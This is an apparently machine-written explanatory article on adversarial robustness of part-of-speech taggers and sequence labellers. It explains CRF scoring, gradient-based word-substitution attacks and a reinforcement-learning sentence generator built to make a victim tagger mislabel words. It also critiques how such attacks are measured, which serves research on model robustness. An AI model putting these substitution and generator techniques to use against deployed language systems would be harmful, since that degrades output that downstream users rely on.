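# Adversarial robustness of part-of-speech tagging and other sequence labelling

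## What a part-of-speech tagger does and what counts as an attack on it

A part-of-speech tagger is a program that labels each word in a text with its grammatical category, such as noun, verb or adjective. The units it labels, called tokens, are usually words and punctuation marks, and the labels are called tags. Taggers are a type of sequence labeller, a program that gives one label to every token in a text. Most named entity recognisers, which mark the tokens that make up names of people, places and organisations, are also sequence labellers.

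Below is one short sentence with its tags under two common schemes.

| Token | Penn Treebank tag | Universal Dependencies tag |
|---|---|---|
| The | DT (determiner) | DET |
| clerk | NN (singular noun) | NOUN |
| will | MD (modal verb) | AUX |
| record | VB (verb, base form) | VERB |
| the | DT (determiner) | DET |
| heavy | JJ (adjective) | ADJ |
| loss | NN (singular noun) | NOUN |
| . | . (final punctuation) | PUNCT |

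The Penn Treebank is a collection of English text that human annotators tagged and parsed. Its *Wall Street Journal* portion, with 45 tags, has long been the standard test for English taggers. The Universal Dependencies project annotates many languages with one set of 17 tags: adjective (ADJ), adposition (ADP, mostly prepositions), adverb (ADV), auxiliary (AUX), coordinating conjunction (CCONJ), determiner (DET), interjection (INTJ), noun (NOUN), numeral (NUM), particle (PART), pronoun (PRON), proper noun (PROPN), punctuation (PUNCT), subordinating conjunction (SCONJ), symbol (SYM), verb (VERB) and a leftover class (X). The Penn tags make finer distinctions, especially among verbs, where they separate six forms, including the base form, the past tense (VBD) and the past participle (VBN). A tagger that mistakes a past tense for a past participle makes an error under the Penn scheme but usually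 not under the universal one, so error rates under the two schemes are not directly comparable.

A dictionary is not enough for tagging, because many common words have several possible tags. *Record* is a verb in the sentence above and a noun in *the clerk lost the record*, and the neighbouring words show which it is. *That* is harder to tag. Manning's 2011 error analysis, *Part-of-Speech Tagging from 97% to 100%*, lists four functions for it, each with its own Penn tag. Sometimes even the whole sentence is not enough to determine the tag. In Manning's example *They set up absurd situations*, *set* may be present or past tense, and a reader needs the surrounding text to know which.

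Part-of-speech tags usually serve as input to other systems. Parsers, which work out how the words of a sentence depend on one another, can use them, and so can coreference systems, which decide when two expressions refer to the same thing. *End-to-end Sequence Labeling via Bi-directional LSTM-CNNs-CRF* (Ma and Hovy, 2016) credits part of the progress in both to such labels. Devopedia's *Part-of-Speech Tagging* also lists information extraction, question answering and text-to-speech. In text-to-speech, a tagging error can put the stress on the wrong syllable, because English stresses *record* on the first syllable as a noun and on the second as a verb. Software that extracts diagnoses and drug names from clinical notes often runs a tagger early on as well. Mistakes in the first stages of such a pipeline snowball through the rest, according to *Improving Part-of-Speech Tagging for NLP Pipelines*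 (Jatav, Teja and colleagues, 2017). But a system that goes from text to answer without a tagging stage, as many built on large language models do, is unaffected when a tagger fails.

### How the taggers work

The feature-based tagger is the oldest design relevant here. The Stanford tagger that Manning describes pairs each candidate tag with information from the sentence, including the word itself, the words up to two places to either side, the neighbouring tags, and the word's "shape", which turns *Mexico* into *Xxxxx*. Training gives each pairing a weight, and the tagger picks the tags with the best total. Its largest version had 737,955 features. The word itself tends to have the most influence. In *a 60% slash in the common stock dividend*, *slash* is a noun, but it appeared only as a verb in the training text, and Manning observes that context rarely overrides such evidence. An attacker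 who can choose the words of a sentence can therefore look for words used as a part of speech that they never had in the training text.

Recurrent networks replaced the hand-written features with learned ones. Huang, Xu and Yu (2015), in *Bidirectional LSTM-CRF Models for Sequence Tagging*, were the first to apply the combination that became standard, and Ma and Hovy's version a year later is the clearest to follow:

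1. A small convolutional network slides a window of three characters along each word and keeps the strongest responses, which capture prefixes, suffixes and capital letters.
2. The tagger joins this result to a word embedding, a list of 100 numbers that represents the word and comes from earlier training on six billion words of text.
3. Two recurrent networks read the sentence, one from left to right and one from right to left, so that the vector for each word carries information from both sides.
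4. A conditional random field (CRF), an output layer that scores whole tag sequences, picks the best sequence for the sentence.

On the *Wall Street Journal* test set, the two recurrent networks alone tagged 96.93% of tokens correctly. Adding the character network raised that to 97.33%, and adding the CRF raised it to 97.55%. Ganesh and Reddy (2025), in *End-to-end Sequence Labeling via Bi-directional LSTM-CNNs-CRF*, a reproduction of Ma and Hovy's paper under the same title, got 97.52%. They tested on 2,416 sentences and Ma and Hovy on 5,462, so the two scores are slightly less comparable than their closeness implies.

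Fine-tuned transformer encoders are the dominant design today. A transformer encoder computes each token's vector using every other token in the sentence. Developers first train the encoder to fill in hidden words in large amounts of raw text, then add a small output layer and continue training on tagged sentences. The output layer usually picks each token's tag separately, without a CRF. An edit can still affect distant tags because each token's vector depends on the whole sentence.

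Prompted large language models have no tag layer. The user supplies the sentence and an instruction, and the model writes the tags as text and may produce too many or too few. Their accuracy on ordinary text is discussed under "Tagging errors in text not written to fool a tagger".

*Bringing Emerging Architectures to Sequence Labeling in NLP* (Ezquerro, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares, 2025) is the most useful current comparison for encoders. It excludes generative models, partly because the team lacked computing power and partly because their earlier work had found that models reading only from left to right tag less well. The right-hand column averages results on eight treebanks, in German, Basque, French, Hebrew, Hungarian, Korean, Polish and Swedish.

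| Tagger | Penn Treebank, % of tokens correct | Eight languages, universal tags, % |
|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa (transformer encoder), fine-tuned | 97.97 | 97.02 |
| The same encoder with a second network judging its tags | 97.91 | 96.94 |
| Mamba-2 (state-space model), fine-tuned | 97.33 | 87.34 |
| Best two-way recurrent network, no pretraining | 96.92 | 87.86 |
| Diffusion tagger on XLM-RoBERTa | 95.83 | 95.61 |

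Weak designs score misleadingly well on English newspaper text. Mamba-2 trails the transformer by less than a point there but by almost ten across the other languages. Ezquerro and colleagues call the tagger in the second row "adversarial" because a second network is trained to detect the first one's mistakes. The term describes only the training method, and they tested neither an attack nor a defence against one.

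### Two ways of counting errors

All these figures count tokens. The token-level error rate is the share of tokens with a wrong tag, 2.45% for Ma and Hovy's tagger. The sentence-level error rate is the share of sentences with at least one wrong tag, and it is far higher. Their test set has 129,654 tokens in 5,462 sentences, about 24 per sentence. If errors struck tokens independently, the chance of getting a 24-token sentence entirely right would be

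0.9755²⁴ ≈ 0.55

so that about 45% of sentences would contain an error. The same sum for the 97.97% of the 2025 transformer gives 61% of sentences free of error. Nine years of work on architectures look small by the first measure and somewhat larger by the second.

Real tagging errors are not independent. Manning's best tagger tagged 97.32% of tokens correctly on the same test set, for which the formula predicts 52% of sentences fully correct, but the observed figure was 56.92%. Part of the gap comes from uneven sentence lengths. For example, a sentence of 4 tokens and one of 44 also average 24 tokens, but at 97.32% accuracy their chances of being fully correct are 90% and 30%, which average 60%. The rest of the gap comes from clustering, with several errors in the same sentence. Manning's figures imply roughly 3,475 wrong tags in about 2,350 sentences, or about 1.5 per sentence with any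 errors.

If close to half of all sentences already contain a tagging error, a wrong tag after an edit is weak evidence that the edit caused it. Anyone testing an attack has to show that the tagger labelled that token correctly before the edit.

The error count also depends on how reliable the treebank's tags are. Manning sorted 100 of the tagger's errors by cause. In 15.5% the treebank's own tag was wrong, in 28% the annotators had followed no consistent standard, and in another 12% the right tag was unclear even in context. More than half of the errors were therefore questionable. When Manning corrected the treebank with a couple of hundred rules and retrained the tagger without changing its design, token accuracy rose to 97.67% and sentence accuracy to 61.81%. In an early experiment that Manning cites, two annotators working from scratch disagreed on 7.2% of tags.

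### What makes an edited sentence an adversarial example

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a reference vocabulary for attacks on machine learning. NIST (2025) defines an evasion attack as one that alters the input to a finished model. The altered input, called an adversarial example, resembles the original but changes the model's prediction in the way the attacker wants. The institute released a new draft in November 2026. According to the announcement by NIST (2026), it concentrates on agents, which are AI systems that take actions, and is open for comment until 18 December. The draft uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where earlier editions used "AI". A September 2026 executive order imposed the new term on federal agencies, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. The draft classifies attacks by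 the type of learning method, the stage of the system's life when they occur, and the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. The attacks in the following sections all occur after training, and the attacker controls the input text and wants wrong output. They differ mainly in what the attackers know and which wrong outputs they will accept.

For a sentence to be an adversarial example for a tagger, people must still be able to read it without trouble, its true tags must be known, and the tagger under attack (the victim tagger) must get at least one of them wrong. The true tags are those a competent annotator would give the sentence as it now stands.

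The second condition is easy to get wrong. Replacing *clerk* with *judge* in the sentence in the first table is a word substitution, which changes one word and leaves the rest alone. *Judge* can be a verb elsewhere, but here it is a noun, so all eight true tags stay the same. If the tagger now marks *judge* as a verb, that is a direct tag error, a wrong tag on the edited word. If it tags *judge* correctly but marks *record* as a noun, that is an indirect tag error, a wrong tag on an unedited word. Replacing *heavy* with *bank* instead changes the true tag in that position from adjective to noun, so a tagger that outputs "noun" is correct. An experimenter who compared the new output with the old tags would wrongly count this as a successful attack.

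Preserving meaning matters less in attacks on taggers than in most attacks on language systems. NIST's 2025 edition lists respect for the meaning of the text among the main difficulties of attacking language models. An attack on a program that judges whether a film review is favourable must preserve the review's opinion, or the correct answer changes. Replacing *clerk* with *judge* changes the meaning of a sentence but not its grammar, and a tagger labels only grammar. The attacker therefore has more words to choose from. The results also depend more on the answer key, and words on which annotators disagree are poor evidence. Manning found *worth* tagged in the treebank as a preposition, an adjective and a noun, in some cases inconsistently.

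In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong answer in advance, for instance that *record* must be tagged as a noun. An untargeted attack succeeds if the tagger gives any wrong answer. Untargeted attacks are easier, and with 45 tags and 24 tokens they can succeed in a great many ways, so their success rates should not be ranked alongside those of targeted attacks.

Attackers also differ in how much they know about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can calculate which change to a word's vector would raise the error most. Because words are discrete, the attacker must then find a real word that lies in roughly that direction. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit sentences and see the output, which may be scores for each tag or just the tags. Gray-box attacks fall in between. An attacker may also build examples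 against their own model and try them on the target, which works when the two models share weaknesses. NIST regards black-box attacks as the most practical and white-box attacks mainly as a test of the worst case. A successful white-box attack is therefore good evidence that a tagger has a weakness, but not that anyone will exploit it. Real attacks can be simple. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, and their makers had used tricks such as cropping and blurring images.

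Testing with random noise is different from any of these. Suppose a 24-word sentence allows 20 substitutes for each word, giving 480 possible single-word edits, and the tagger fails on 5 of them. An experimenter who picks edits at random will see a failure only about 1% of the time and may call the tagger robust, but an attacker who tries all 480 will always find one. Noise tests are useful for measuring how a tagger copes with typing errors and the like, but a good score is weak evidence that it can withstand an attacker who searches for harmful edits. A failed search is also weak evidence, since the attacker may not have tried the edits that work.

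## How one changed word can alter several tags

Replacing one word in a sentence can change the tags of other words. In some taggers this happens because the output layer picks all the tags together, and in others because each tag's score depends on the surrounding words.

### How a CRF scores a sentence

A conditional random field uses two sets of scores. The word scores come from the layers beneath it and give a number for each tag a word could have. The adjacent-tag scores give a number for each pair of neighbouring tags, such as adjective then noun. The tagger learns these in training, and as Huang and colleagues point out, they do not depend on position, so the same table applies at the start and the end of a sentence. Lample, Ballesteros and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Architectures for Named Entity Recognition*, add the two sets together to score a whole tag sequence y for a sentence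 X:

s(X, y) = Σ P(i, yᵢ) + Σ A(yᵢ, yᵢ₊₁)

Here P(i, yᵢ) is the word score for giving word i the tag yᵢ, and A(yᵢ, yᵢ₊₁) is the adjacent-tag score for that tag and the next one. The probability of a sequence is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all possible sequences.

The adjacent-tag scores reflect grammar. In the *Wall Street Journal* text, the word after an adjective is a singular noun 45% of the time and a base-form verb 0.01% of the time. *Sequence Labeling for Parts of Speech and Named Entities* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives these figures for an older type of tagger, but a CRF trained on the same text should learn a high score for adjective-noun pairs and a low one for adjective-verb pairs.

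With 45 tags, a 24-word sentence has about 5 × 10³⁹ possible tag sequences, too many to score separately. Because each adjacent-tag score involves only two neighbouring tags, the Viterbi algorithm can find the best sequence without scoring them all. It works from left to right and, for each possible tag of the current word, keeps only the best-scoring sequence that ends in that tag, along with a pointer to the previous tag. At the last word, it picks the tag with the highest score and follows the pointers back to recover the full sequence. For the same 24 words, this takes about 47,000 additions.

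### A worked example

The scores below are invented to show the mechanism. The original sentence is *The company plans cuts*, and the edit replaces *company* with *firm*. *The* can only be a determiner (D). Each of the other words can be a noun (N), verb (V) or adjective (A) only if the table gives a score for that tag.

| Word | N | V | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| company | 4 | – | 0 |
| firm | 2 | – | 2.5 |
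| plans | 1.8 | 2 | – |
| cuts | 1.6 | 1.5 | – |

The adjacent-tag scores are 1 for D–N, D–A, N–V and V–N, 0.5 for N–N, 1.5 for A–N, and −2 for A–V and V–V. Each version of the sentence has eight possible readings.

| Tags of the last three words | Score with *company* | Score with *firm* |
|---|---|---|
| N V N | **10.6** | 8.6 |
| N N V | 9.8 | 7.8 |
| N N N | 9.4 | 7.4 |
| N V V | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| A N V | 6.8 | **9.3** |
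| A N N | 6.4 | 8.9 |
| A V N | 3.6 | 6.1 |
| A V V | 0.5 | 3.0 |

The tagger correctly tags *company plans cuts* as N V N, meaning that a company is planning some cuts. When *firm* replaces *company*, it picks A N V, as if some firm plans were cutting something. The correct tags are still N V N, so the tagger now gets all three wrong. The adjective tag on *firm* is a direct error, and the wrong tags on *plans* and *cuts* are indirect errors.

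The Viterbi algorithm reaches this result as follows:

1. At *firm*, the noun tag scores 1 + 2 = 3 and the adjective tag 1 + 2.5 = 3.5.
2. At *plans*, the best route to the noun tag comes from the adjective and scores 3.5 + 1.5 + 1.8 = 6.8. The best route to the verb tag comes from the noun and scores 3 + 1 + 2 = 6.
3. At *cuts*, both tags are best reached from the noun tag on *plans*. The noun tag scores 6.8 + 0.5 + 1.6 = 8.9 and the verb tag 6.8 + 1 + 1.5 = 9.3.
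4. The verb tag wins, and the pointers lead back through noun to adjective.

Without the adjacent-tag scores, each word would take its own best tag. The original sentence would still be tagged N V N, and the edited one would be tagged A V N, with only *firm* wrong. With those scores, the other two tags also change, because the words' own scores favour the correct tags by only 0.2 for *plans* and 0.1 for *cuts*. An adjective before *plans* strongly favours tagging it as a noun, and a noun at *plans* then favours a verb at *cuts*.

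In this example, the tagger gets three of the four tokens wrong, whereas a tagger without adjacent-tag scores would have got one wrong. Either way, one sentence contains an error. Indirect errors therefore raise the token-level error rate but not the sentence-level rate.

In the table, every reading that begins with N loses 2 points when *firm* replaces *company*, so those readings keep their order. If the tagger had kept the noun tag on *firm*, it would have kept the other tags too. More generally, when an edit changes only the edited word's own scores, a CRF makes indirect errors only if the edited word's tag also changes. The changed tags then form an unbroken run that includes the edited word, because once a word keeps its old tag, the best tags for the words beyond it are also unchanged. (Exact ties are an exception.) A wrong tag further away, with unchanged tags in between, must have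 another cause.

A real tagger might also be harder to fool than the one in this example. In the wrong reading, the plural noun *plans* is the subject of the singular verb *cuts*, so the two don't agree. The tags N and V do not record number, but the Penn Treebank has separate tags for plural nouns and third-person singular verbs. A CRF trained with the Penn tags could learn a low score for that pair of tags and avoid this mistake.

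### Indirect errors without a CRF

Most current transformer taggers pick each tag separately, without scoring adjacent tags, but replacing *company* with *firm* still changes the vector for *plans* and the tag scores computed from it. Suppose the noun score of *plans* rises from 1.8 to 2.1 while its verb score stays at 2. The tagger then changes its tag from verb to noun. *Firm* may still get the right tag, and the error can appear anywhere in the sentence.

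In a recurrent tagger with a CRF, one changed word can alter the tags of other words directly, by changing their scores, or indirectly, through the tags next to them. The same is true of feature-based taggers, but over a shorter range. The Stanford tagger's features cover two words on either side, so a new word directly changes the scores of at most four neighbours, though dependencies between adjacent tags can spread the effect further.

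The CRF route probably matters more for some tasks than others. Lample and colleagues say that choosing each tag separately works surprisingly well for part-of-speech tagging but is limiting for named entities, where the tags obey strict rules. For example, a tag for the inside of a person's name cannot follow a tag for the beginning of a location. Strong adjacent-tag scores can correct a single wrong tag, but they can also spread the error to neighbouring tags.

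Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, replaced tokens in Wikipedia text and compared the internal vectors of GPT-2, a 2019 language model rather than a tagger, before and after. The vectors generally became less similar as the share of replaced tokens grew, and replacements chosen to do harm changed them more than random replacements at the same positions. The comparison pools edited and unedited positions, so it does not isolate the effect on unedited words. GPT-2 also reads only from left to right, so an edit cannot affect the vectors of earlier tokens, though it can in the encoders used for tagging.

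### Using the gradient to choose a substitute

An attacker with access to the model's weights does not have to try every possible word. The usual starting point is the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. For a tagger it is

J = −log P(y | X)

where y is the sequence of true tags. The less probable the tagger finds the true tags, the higher the loss, so an attacker looks for the substitute that raises J most.

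Let e be the vector of the word to be replaced and e′ the vector of a candidate. The gradient g lists how steeply J rises with each number in e. If J were a straight line between the two words, the loss after the swap would be

J(e′) ≈ J(e) + g · (e′ − e)

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. This is a first-order estimate, so called because it uses slopes and ignores curvature. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, a survey of such attacks, note that both the direction and the length of the jump matter. Since J(e) and g · e are the same for every candidate, the attacker can rank the whole vocabulary by g · e′ alone.

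*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) developed this method for swapping characters in news articles and then extended it to words. Checking 20 substitutes for each word of the 24-word sentence exactly would take 480 runs of the tagger. The gradient gives estimates for all 480 substitutions after one forward and one backward pass through the network.

A second version moves the vector first and then looks for a word. It uses the fast gradient sign method, which *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced for images. If no number in the input may change by more than a small amount ε, the straight-line estimate rises most when every number changes by exactly ε, up where the slope is positive and down where it is negative. The changed image is still valid, but a word vector moved this way usually matches no real word. In *Adversarial Attack and Defense of Structured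 Prediction Models*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2020) therefore replace the original word with the one whose vector is closest to the new point. They use this method as the baseline for their own attack on taggers, covered under "Controlled attacks on part-of-speech taggers".

The word nearest to the end of the gradient step can have a lower estimated loss increase than a word farther away. Suppose that vectors have two numbers, the original word is at (0, 0), the gradient is (1, 0) and the step leads to (1, 0). A candidate at (0.9, 0.5) is closer to that point than one at (2.2, 0), but its estimated loss increase is 0.9, against 2.2. The step size is also hard to choose. If it is too small, the nearest word is the original, and if it is large, the straight-line estimate becomes less reliable.

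Han and colleagues' formula for the step has a sign error. Their text describes adding a step in the direction of the gradient of the negative log likelihood, J, which raises the loss. But the formula uses the gradient of log P, which points the opposite way. If log P has a slope of +0.5 in one coordinate, adding 0.1 to that coordinate raises log P by about 0.05, which makes the true tags more probable. To do harm, the attacker must subtract the step or put a minus sign in front of log P. The standard formula, as printed in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), adds the sign of the gradient of the loss. Since Han and colleagues describe the step correctly in words, the error is probably a slip in the notation, but a program that repeated it would produce too weak a baseline.

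### Why the estimate can fail

A first-order estimate is accurate for small steps, but changing a word is not a small step. Roth and colleagues note that the method assumes that the loss is nearly linear around the original input and that everything else stays fixed while one feature changes. They think neither assumption holds in most cases, though the search usually finds a successful example anyway.

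The invented sentence shows how large the error can be. With *company*, the probability of the correct reading is 55% and the loss is 0.61. With *firm*, they are 19% and 1.66, so the loss rises by 1.05. For the estimate, the relevant slopes are those of the loss with respect to the noun and adjective scores of the edited word. Before the swap the tagger is 97.9% sure that *company* is a noun, which makes both slopes tiny, −0.021 for the noun score and +0.021 for the adjective score. The swap lowers the noun score by 2 and raises the adjective score by 2.5, so the estimated increase is

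0.021 × (2 + 2.5) ≈ 0.09

The true increase is about eleven times as large as the estimate. The adjective readings start out so improbable that a slight change in their scores barely affects the loss, which climbs steeply only once their probability becomes substantial. Within the CRF layer, the estimate can be too low but never too high, because the loss curves upwards as a function of the scores. In the network beneath it, the loss doesn't necessarily curve upwards, so the estimate can be wrong in either direction.

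Some taggers also use spelling. In Ma and Hovy's tagger, substituting a word changes both the word embedding and the vector that the character network computes from the letters. An estimate based on the embedding alone leaves out the change in the character vector.

In *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018) measured the accuracy of such estimates for a translation system. They changed one character in every word of German sentences and compared the estimated and actual increases in the translator's loss. The rank correlation was 0.61 (1 means identical order), and they concluded that the estimate is good enough for ranking edits. However, they added up the changes over each sentence. Longer sentences contribute more terms to both totals, so part of the correlation may come from length.

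*Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (Su, Nakov and Cardie, 2024) tests more directly how often the gradient's first choice is the best one. In its study of systems that retrieve passages to match a query, the gradient ranked the best token first 9% of the time and in the top ten 58% of the time. *GlitchMiner* (2024), which presents a method for finding tokens that make language models malfunction, attributes such errors to the distance between tokens, so its search stays close to the starting point, where the estimate is more accurate.

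Another solution is to use the gradient only to pick a shortlist of replacement tokens, then run the model on each one. Chan and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, replacing up to 30% of the input tokens. The average loss per token was 3.92 on the unaltered text, 8.91 when they always took the gradient's first choice, and 11.65 when they checked a shortlist of 100. In their main experiment, which used a shortlist of 50, random tokens at the same positions gave 8.52. The gradient's first choice therefore raised the loss only slightly more than random tokens did, and most of the attack's advantage came from checking the candidates.

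### The true tags may change too

The loss J depends on the true tags, which an edit can change. Han and colleagues give the example *I am a writer*, where one gradient step turns *am* into *fires* and produces the ungrammatical *I fires a writer*. Even when corrected to *I fire a writer*, the sentence has a different grammatical structure from the original. The attacker no longer knows the true tags and so cannot compute the loss for a second step. Attacks on text classifiers seldom have this problem, because a small edit usually leaves the category unchanged.

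The example concerns parsing. In tagging, whether replacing *am* with *fire* changes the true tag depends on the tag set. It does in Universal Dependencies, where *am* is an auxiliary here and *fire* is a verb. It does not in the Penn Treebank, which gives both words the tag for a present-tense verb that is not third-person singular. *Fires* in *I fires a writer* has no clear tag under either scheme. An annotator might tag it as a third-person verb because of its form, or as a plural noun.

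Attackers can avoid the problem by restricting the substitutes. Roth and colleagues describe the standard procedure: collect candidates from a source such as a thesaurus, then remove those with a different part of speech from the original. Such restrictions can leave few adversarial examples. When Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a program that rated film reviews, they required substitutes to have the same part of speech and a closely similar meaning, and they excluded very common words such as *the*. They found only 41 adversarial examples, from 2% of the reviews that the program had rated correctly. An attack on a tagger can drop the condition on meaning and swap opposites such as *fast* and *slow*, which often have similar vectors.

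The filter still has to determine the new word's part of speech in context. A dictionary can't always settle this, because it lists words such as *firm* as both a noun and an adjective. According to Jurafsky and Martin, 14% of the distinct words in the *Wall Street Journal* text have more than one tag, and these words account for 55% of the running text. Excluding them would make the edited word's tag certain, but it would also remove the words most likely to cause an error, including *firm*. A tagger used as the filter would reject good examples whenever it made the same mistake as the victim model.

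Even a perfect filter would check only the edited word. Replacing *fed* with *let* in *He fed her duck* changes *duck* from a noun to a verb. The substitution would pass the filter because *fed* and *let* are both past-tense verbs. An experimenter who kept the old tags would then count a correct tag for *duck* as an indirect error.

Having people tag the edited sentences is closest to the definition of a true tag, but it is slow, so samples are small. Han and colleagues had two trained volunteers label 50 sentences and a third check the labels. With 50 sentences, a measured success rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. In their parsing experiment, Han and colleagues also showed the volunteers the output of two other parsers, which may have influenced the answers. People also make mistakes. Jurafsky and Martin put human accuracy at about 97%, the same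 as good taggers, and Manning found that many disputed tags have no settled answer. People probably disagree more on adversarial sentences, since a search for tagger errors tends to find ambiguous words.

Using reference taggers is the easiest remedy but the least certain. Han and colleagues ran two other taggers on each edited sentence and treated the tags they agreed on as correct, "no matter whether the prediction is actually right or wrong". They advise choosing accurate taggers of different designs, so that the two are unlikely to make the same mistake. But different designs do not help much if the training text is the same, because a word that is tagged inconsistently in the Penn Treebank may cause errors in every tagger trained on it.

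Searching for disagreement between the victim and the reference taggers also creates a selection effect, because the attack will find sentences where both references are wrong and the victim is right, as well as ones where the victim is wrong. Error rates measured against the references can therefore be much higher than those found by people. For Han and colleagues' gradient baseline, comparison with the references showed errors in 71.6% of sentences, while volunteers found them in 16% of a much smaller sample. The best compromise is probably to use reference taggers to pick out apparent successes and have people tag those sentences without seeing any tagger's output.

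Formal analysis shows that one substitution can flip several tags, but not how common this is. In the invented example, all three tags flip because the adjective score of *firm* is 2.5. If it were 1.7, the tagger would keep N V N and make no error. Only tests on real sentences can show how often a real substitute overcomes a trained tagger's preference for the correct tags.

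## Controlled attacks on part-of-speech taggers

The most detailed published attack on a part-of-speech tagger appears to be that of Han and colleagues in 2020. They altered sentences from the Penn Treebank in two ways and counted how often the tagger then made errors. The first method was the single gradient step described above, which shifts the word vectors and substitutes the nearest real words. The second was a neural network trained to rewrite whole sentences.

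The attack targeted Ma and Hovy's 2016 tagger, a recurrent network with a CRF. Two older taggers served as references: a 2015 release of the Stanford tagger, whose design dates from 2003, and Senna, a neural tagger from 2011.

### How the sentence generator learns

The rewriting network has two halves. An encoder reads the original sentence, and a decoder writes a new one word by word, looking back at the encoder's vectors as it goes. The new sentence can therefore be longer or shorter than the original. Han and colleagues trained it in two stages:

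1. They hid some of the words in unlabelled treebank sentences and trained the generator to restore them. This taught it to write sentences close to its input.
2. They then let it write freely. For each new sentence, the victim and both references produced tags, a formula turned these into a reward, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called REINFORCE made high-scoring sentences more probable.

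Reinforcement learning suits the task because it needs only the reward, so the attacker does not have to calculate gradients through the taggers. This makes the attack black-box, but the attacker needs the victim's tags for every sentence the generator writes during training. Training took three passes through the data, at about 22 hours each. Afterwards, the generator works without access to the victim.

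The experiment used one rewrite of each original sentence. An attacker who could still query the victim might generate many versions and keep whichever worked, so this method could achieve higher success rates than those below.

### The reward on a small example

The reward for tagging is

s = s_p + 0.001 · s_f + 30 · s_m

The first term compares the three taggers. If A stands for the victim's tags, B for the Stanford tagger's and C for Senna's, then

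s_p = −f(A, B) − f(A, C) + f(B, C)

Han and colleagues describe f as a measure of difference, but the signs in their formula are correct only if f measures agreement. If f measured difference, the formula would penalise the case they want, in which the two references agree with each other and the victim disagrees with both. If f instead counts the tokens to which two taggers give the same tag, each token adds 1 to s_p when only the victim's tag differs, 0 when all three tags differ, and −1 otherwise.

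The second term, s_f, is the negative of the sentence's perplexity under GPT-2. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model, and fluent text usually has a low value. The third, s_m, is BERTScore, which compares the vectors of the old and new sentences and is close to 1 when their meanings are similar.

Suppose the generator turns *The clerk will record the heavy loss.* into *The judge will record the heavy loss.* The victim now tags *record* as a noun, and both references correctly tag it as a verb. All three agree on the other seven tokens. With invented values for perplexity and BERTScore, the sums are:

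| | Unchanged sentence | With *judge* |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens on which victim and Stanford agree | 8 | 7 |
| Tokens on which victim and Senna agree | 8 | 7 |
| Tokens on which Stanford and Senna agree | 8 | 8 |
| s_p | −8 | −6 |
| Perplexity, and 0.001 · s_f | 150, giving −0.15 | 160, giving −0.16 |
| BERTScore, and 30 · s_m | 1.00, giving 30 | 0.97, giving 29.1 |
| Total reward | 21.85 | 22.94 |

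The edited sentence scores higher, so training would make such edits more common. If Senna had also tagged *record* as a noun, s_p would have been −8 and the total 20.94, lower than the unedited sentence's score. The reward therefore trains the generator to produce sentences that only the victim mistags, rather than sentences that would mislead taggers in general.

The outcome depends on the scale of f, which Han and colleagues do not specify. If f were the share of matching tokens instead of the number, the unchanged sentence would score higher (28.85 against 28.19), and the generator would do best by copying its input. The main text and the appendix also give learning rates for the generator that differ by a factor of ten. Han and colleagues state in the main text that the victim has the same settings as Ma and Hovy's tagger, but the appendix lists different word vectors.

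### What the attack achieved

The table below gives the results, on the assumption that reference B is the Stanford tagger. Han and colleagues label the references B and C, and they list the Stanford tagger first. "Combined" is the figure they present as the victim's error rate against the consensus of the two references.

| | Original sentences | One-step substitution | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|
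| Tokens: differs from Stanford, % | 1.9 | 3.8 | 9.2 |
| Tokens: differs from Senna, % | 2.1 | 4.2 | 7.3 |
| Tokens: combined, % | 3.2 | 6.5 | 14.5 |
| Sentences: differs from Stanford, % | 30.6 | 55.6 | 78.1 |
| Sentences: differs from Senna, % | 35.5 | 57.5 | 73.3 |
| Sentences: combined, % | 45.7 | 71.6 | 89.0 |
| Tokens wrong according to volunteers, % | not reported | 1.8 | 8.1 |
| Sentences with an error according to volunteers, % | not reported | 16 | 52 |
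| Perplexity under GPT-2 | 156 | 354 | 143 |
| Fluency according to volunteers, 1 to 5 | 4.64 | 3.98 | 3.88 |

Substitution doubled the token-level error rate on the combined measure, and the generator more than quadrupled it. The volunteers, who checked 50 sentences, also found the generator far more harmful, but their error counts were much lower.

By perplexity, the generator's sentences are slightly more fluent than the newspaper's own, and the substituted ones are much less fluent. But the volunteers rated both kinds of altered sentence about equally, and well below the originals. The generator was rewarded partly for low perplexity, so it probably learned to write text that GPT-2 predicts easily, which does not necessarily read well.

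### Checking the error counts

The combined figure of 45.7% for the original sentences cannot have come from the method Han and colleagues describe. They say that they discarded the sentences on which the references disagree and used the shared output for the rest as the answer key. That method could give at most about 32%. Whenever the references disagree, the victim must differ from at least one of them, so those sentences count towards the 30.6% in the table, the 35.5%, or both. The method gives its highest figure when the references disagree on 4.9% of sentences and the victim differs from both on 30.6%, which is 32% of the sentences that remain.

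All the combined figures fit another definition, under which the victim fails if it differs from either reference. This test is much looser, because a mistake by Senna counts against the victim even when the victim and the Stanford tagger are both right. This definition would also explain why almost half of the unaltered sentences "fail".

If this reading is correct, the victim differed from both references on 1.9 + 2.1 − 3.2 = 0.8% of tokens in the original sentences. The same calculation gives 1.5% after substitution and 2.0% for the generator. These shares include every case in which the victim disagreed with two references that agreed with each other, which is what the reward was meant to produce. By this stricter count, the generator was only slightly better than substitution.

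The volunteers nevertheless found that 8.1% of the victim's tags on the generator's sentences were wrong. If the victim differed from both references on only 2.0% of tokens, then for most of the victim's errors, at least one reference must have made the same mistake. The generator may have succeeded mainly by writing awkward sentences that are hard for any tagger, even though its reward was designed to find weaknesses specific to the victim. This inference is tentative because the sample contained only 50 sentences.

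The references also miss real errors. The victim gets 2.45% of tokens wrong against the treebank's own tags, but it differs from the Stanford tagger on only 1.9%. The Stanford tagger must therefore give the same wrong tag on at least 0.55% of tokens, which is more than a fifth of the victim's errors.

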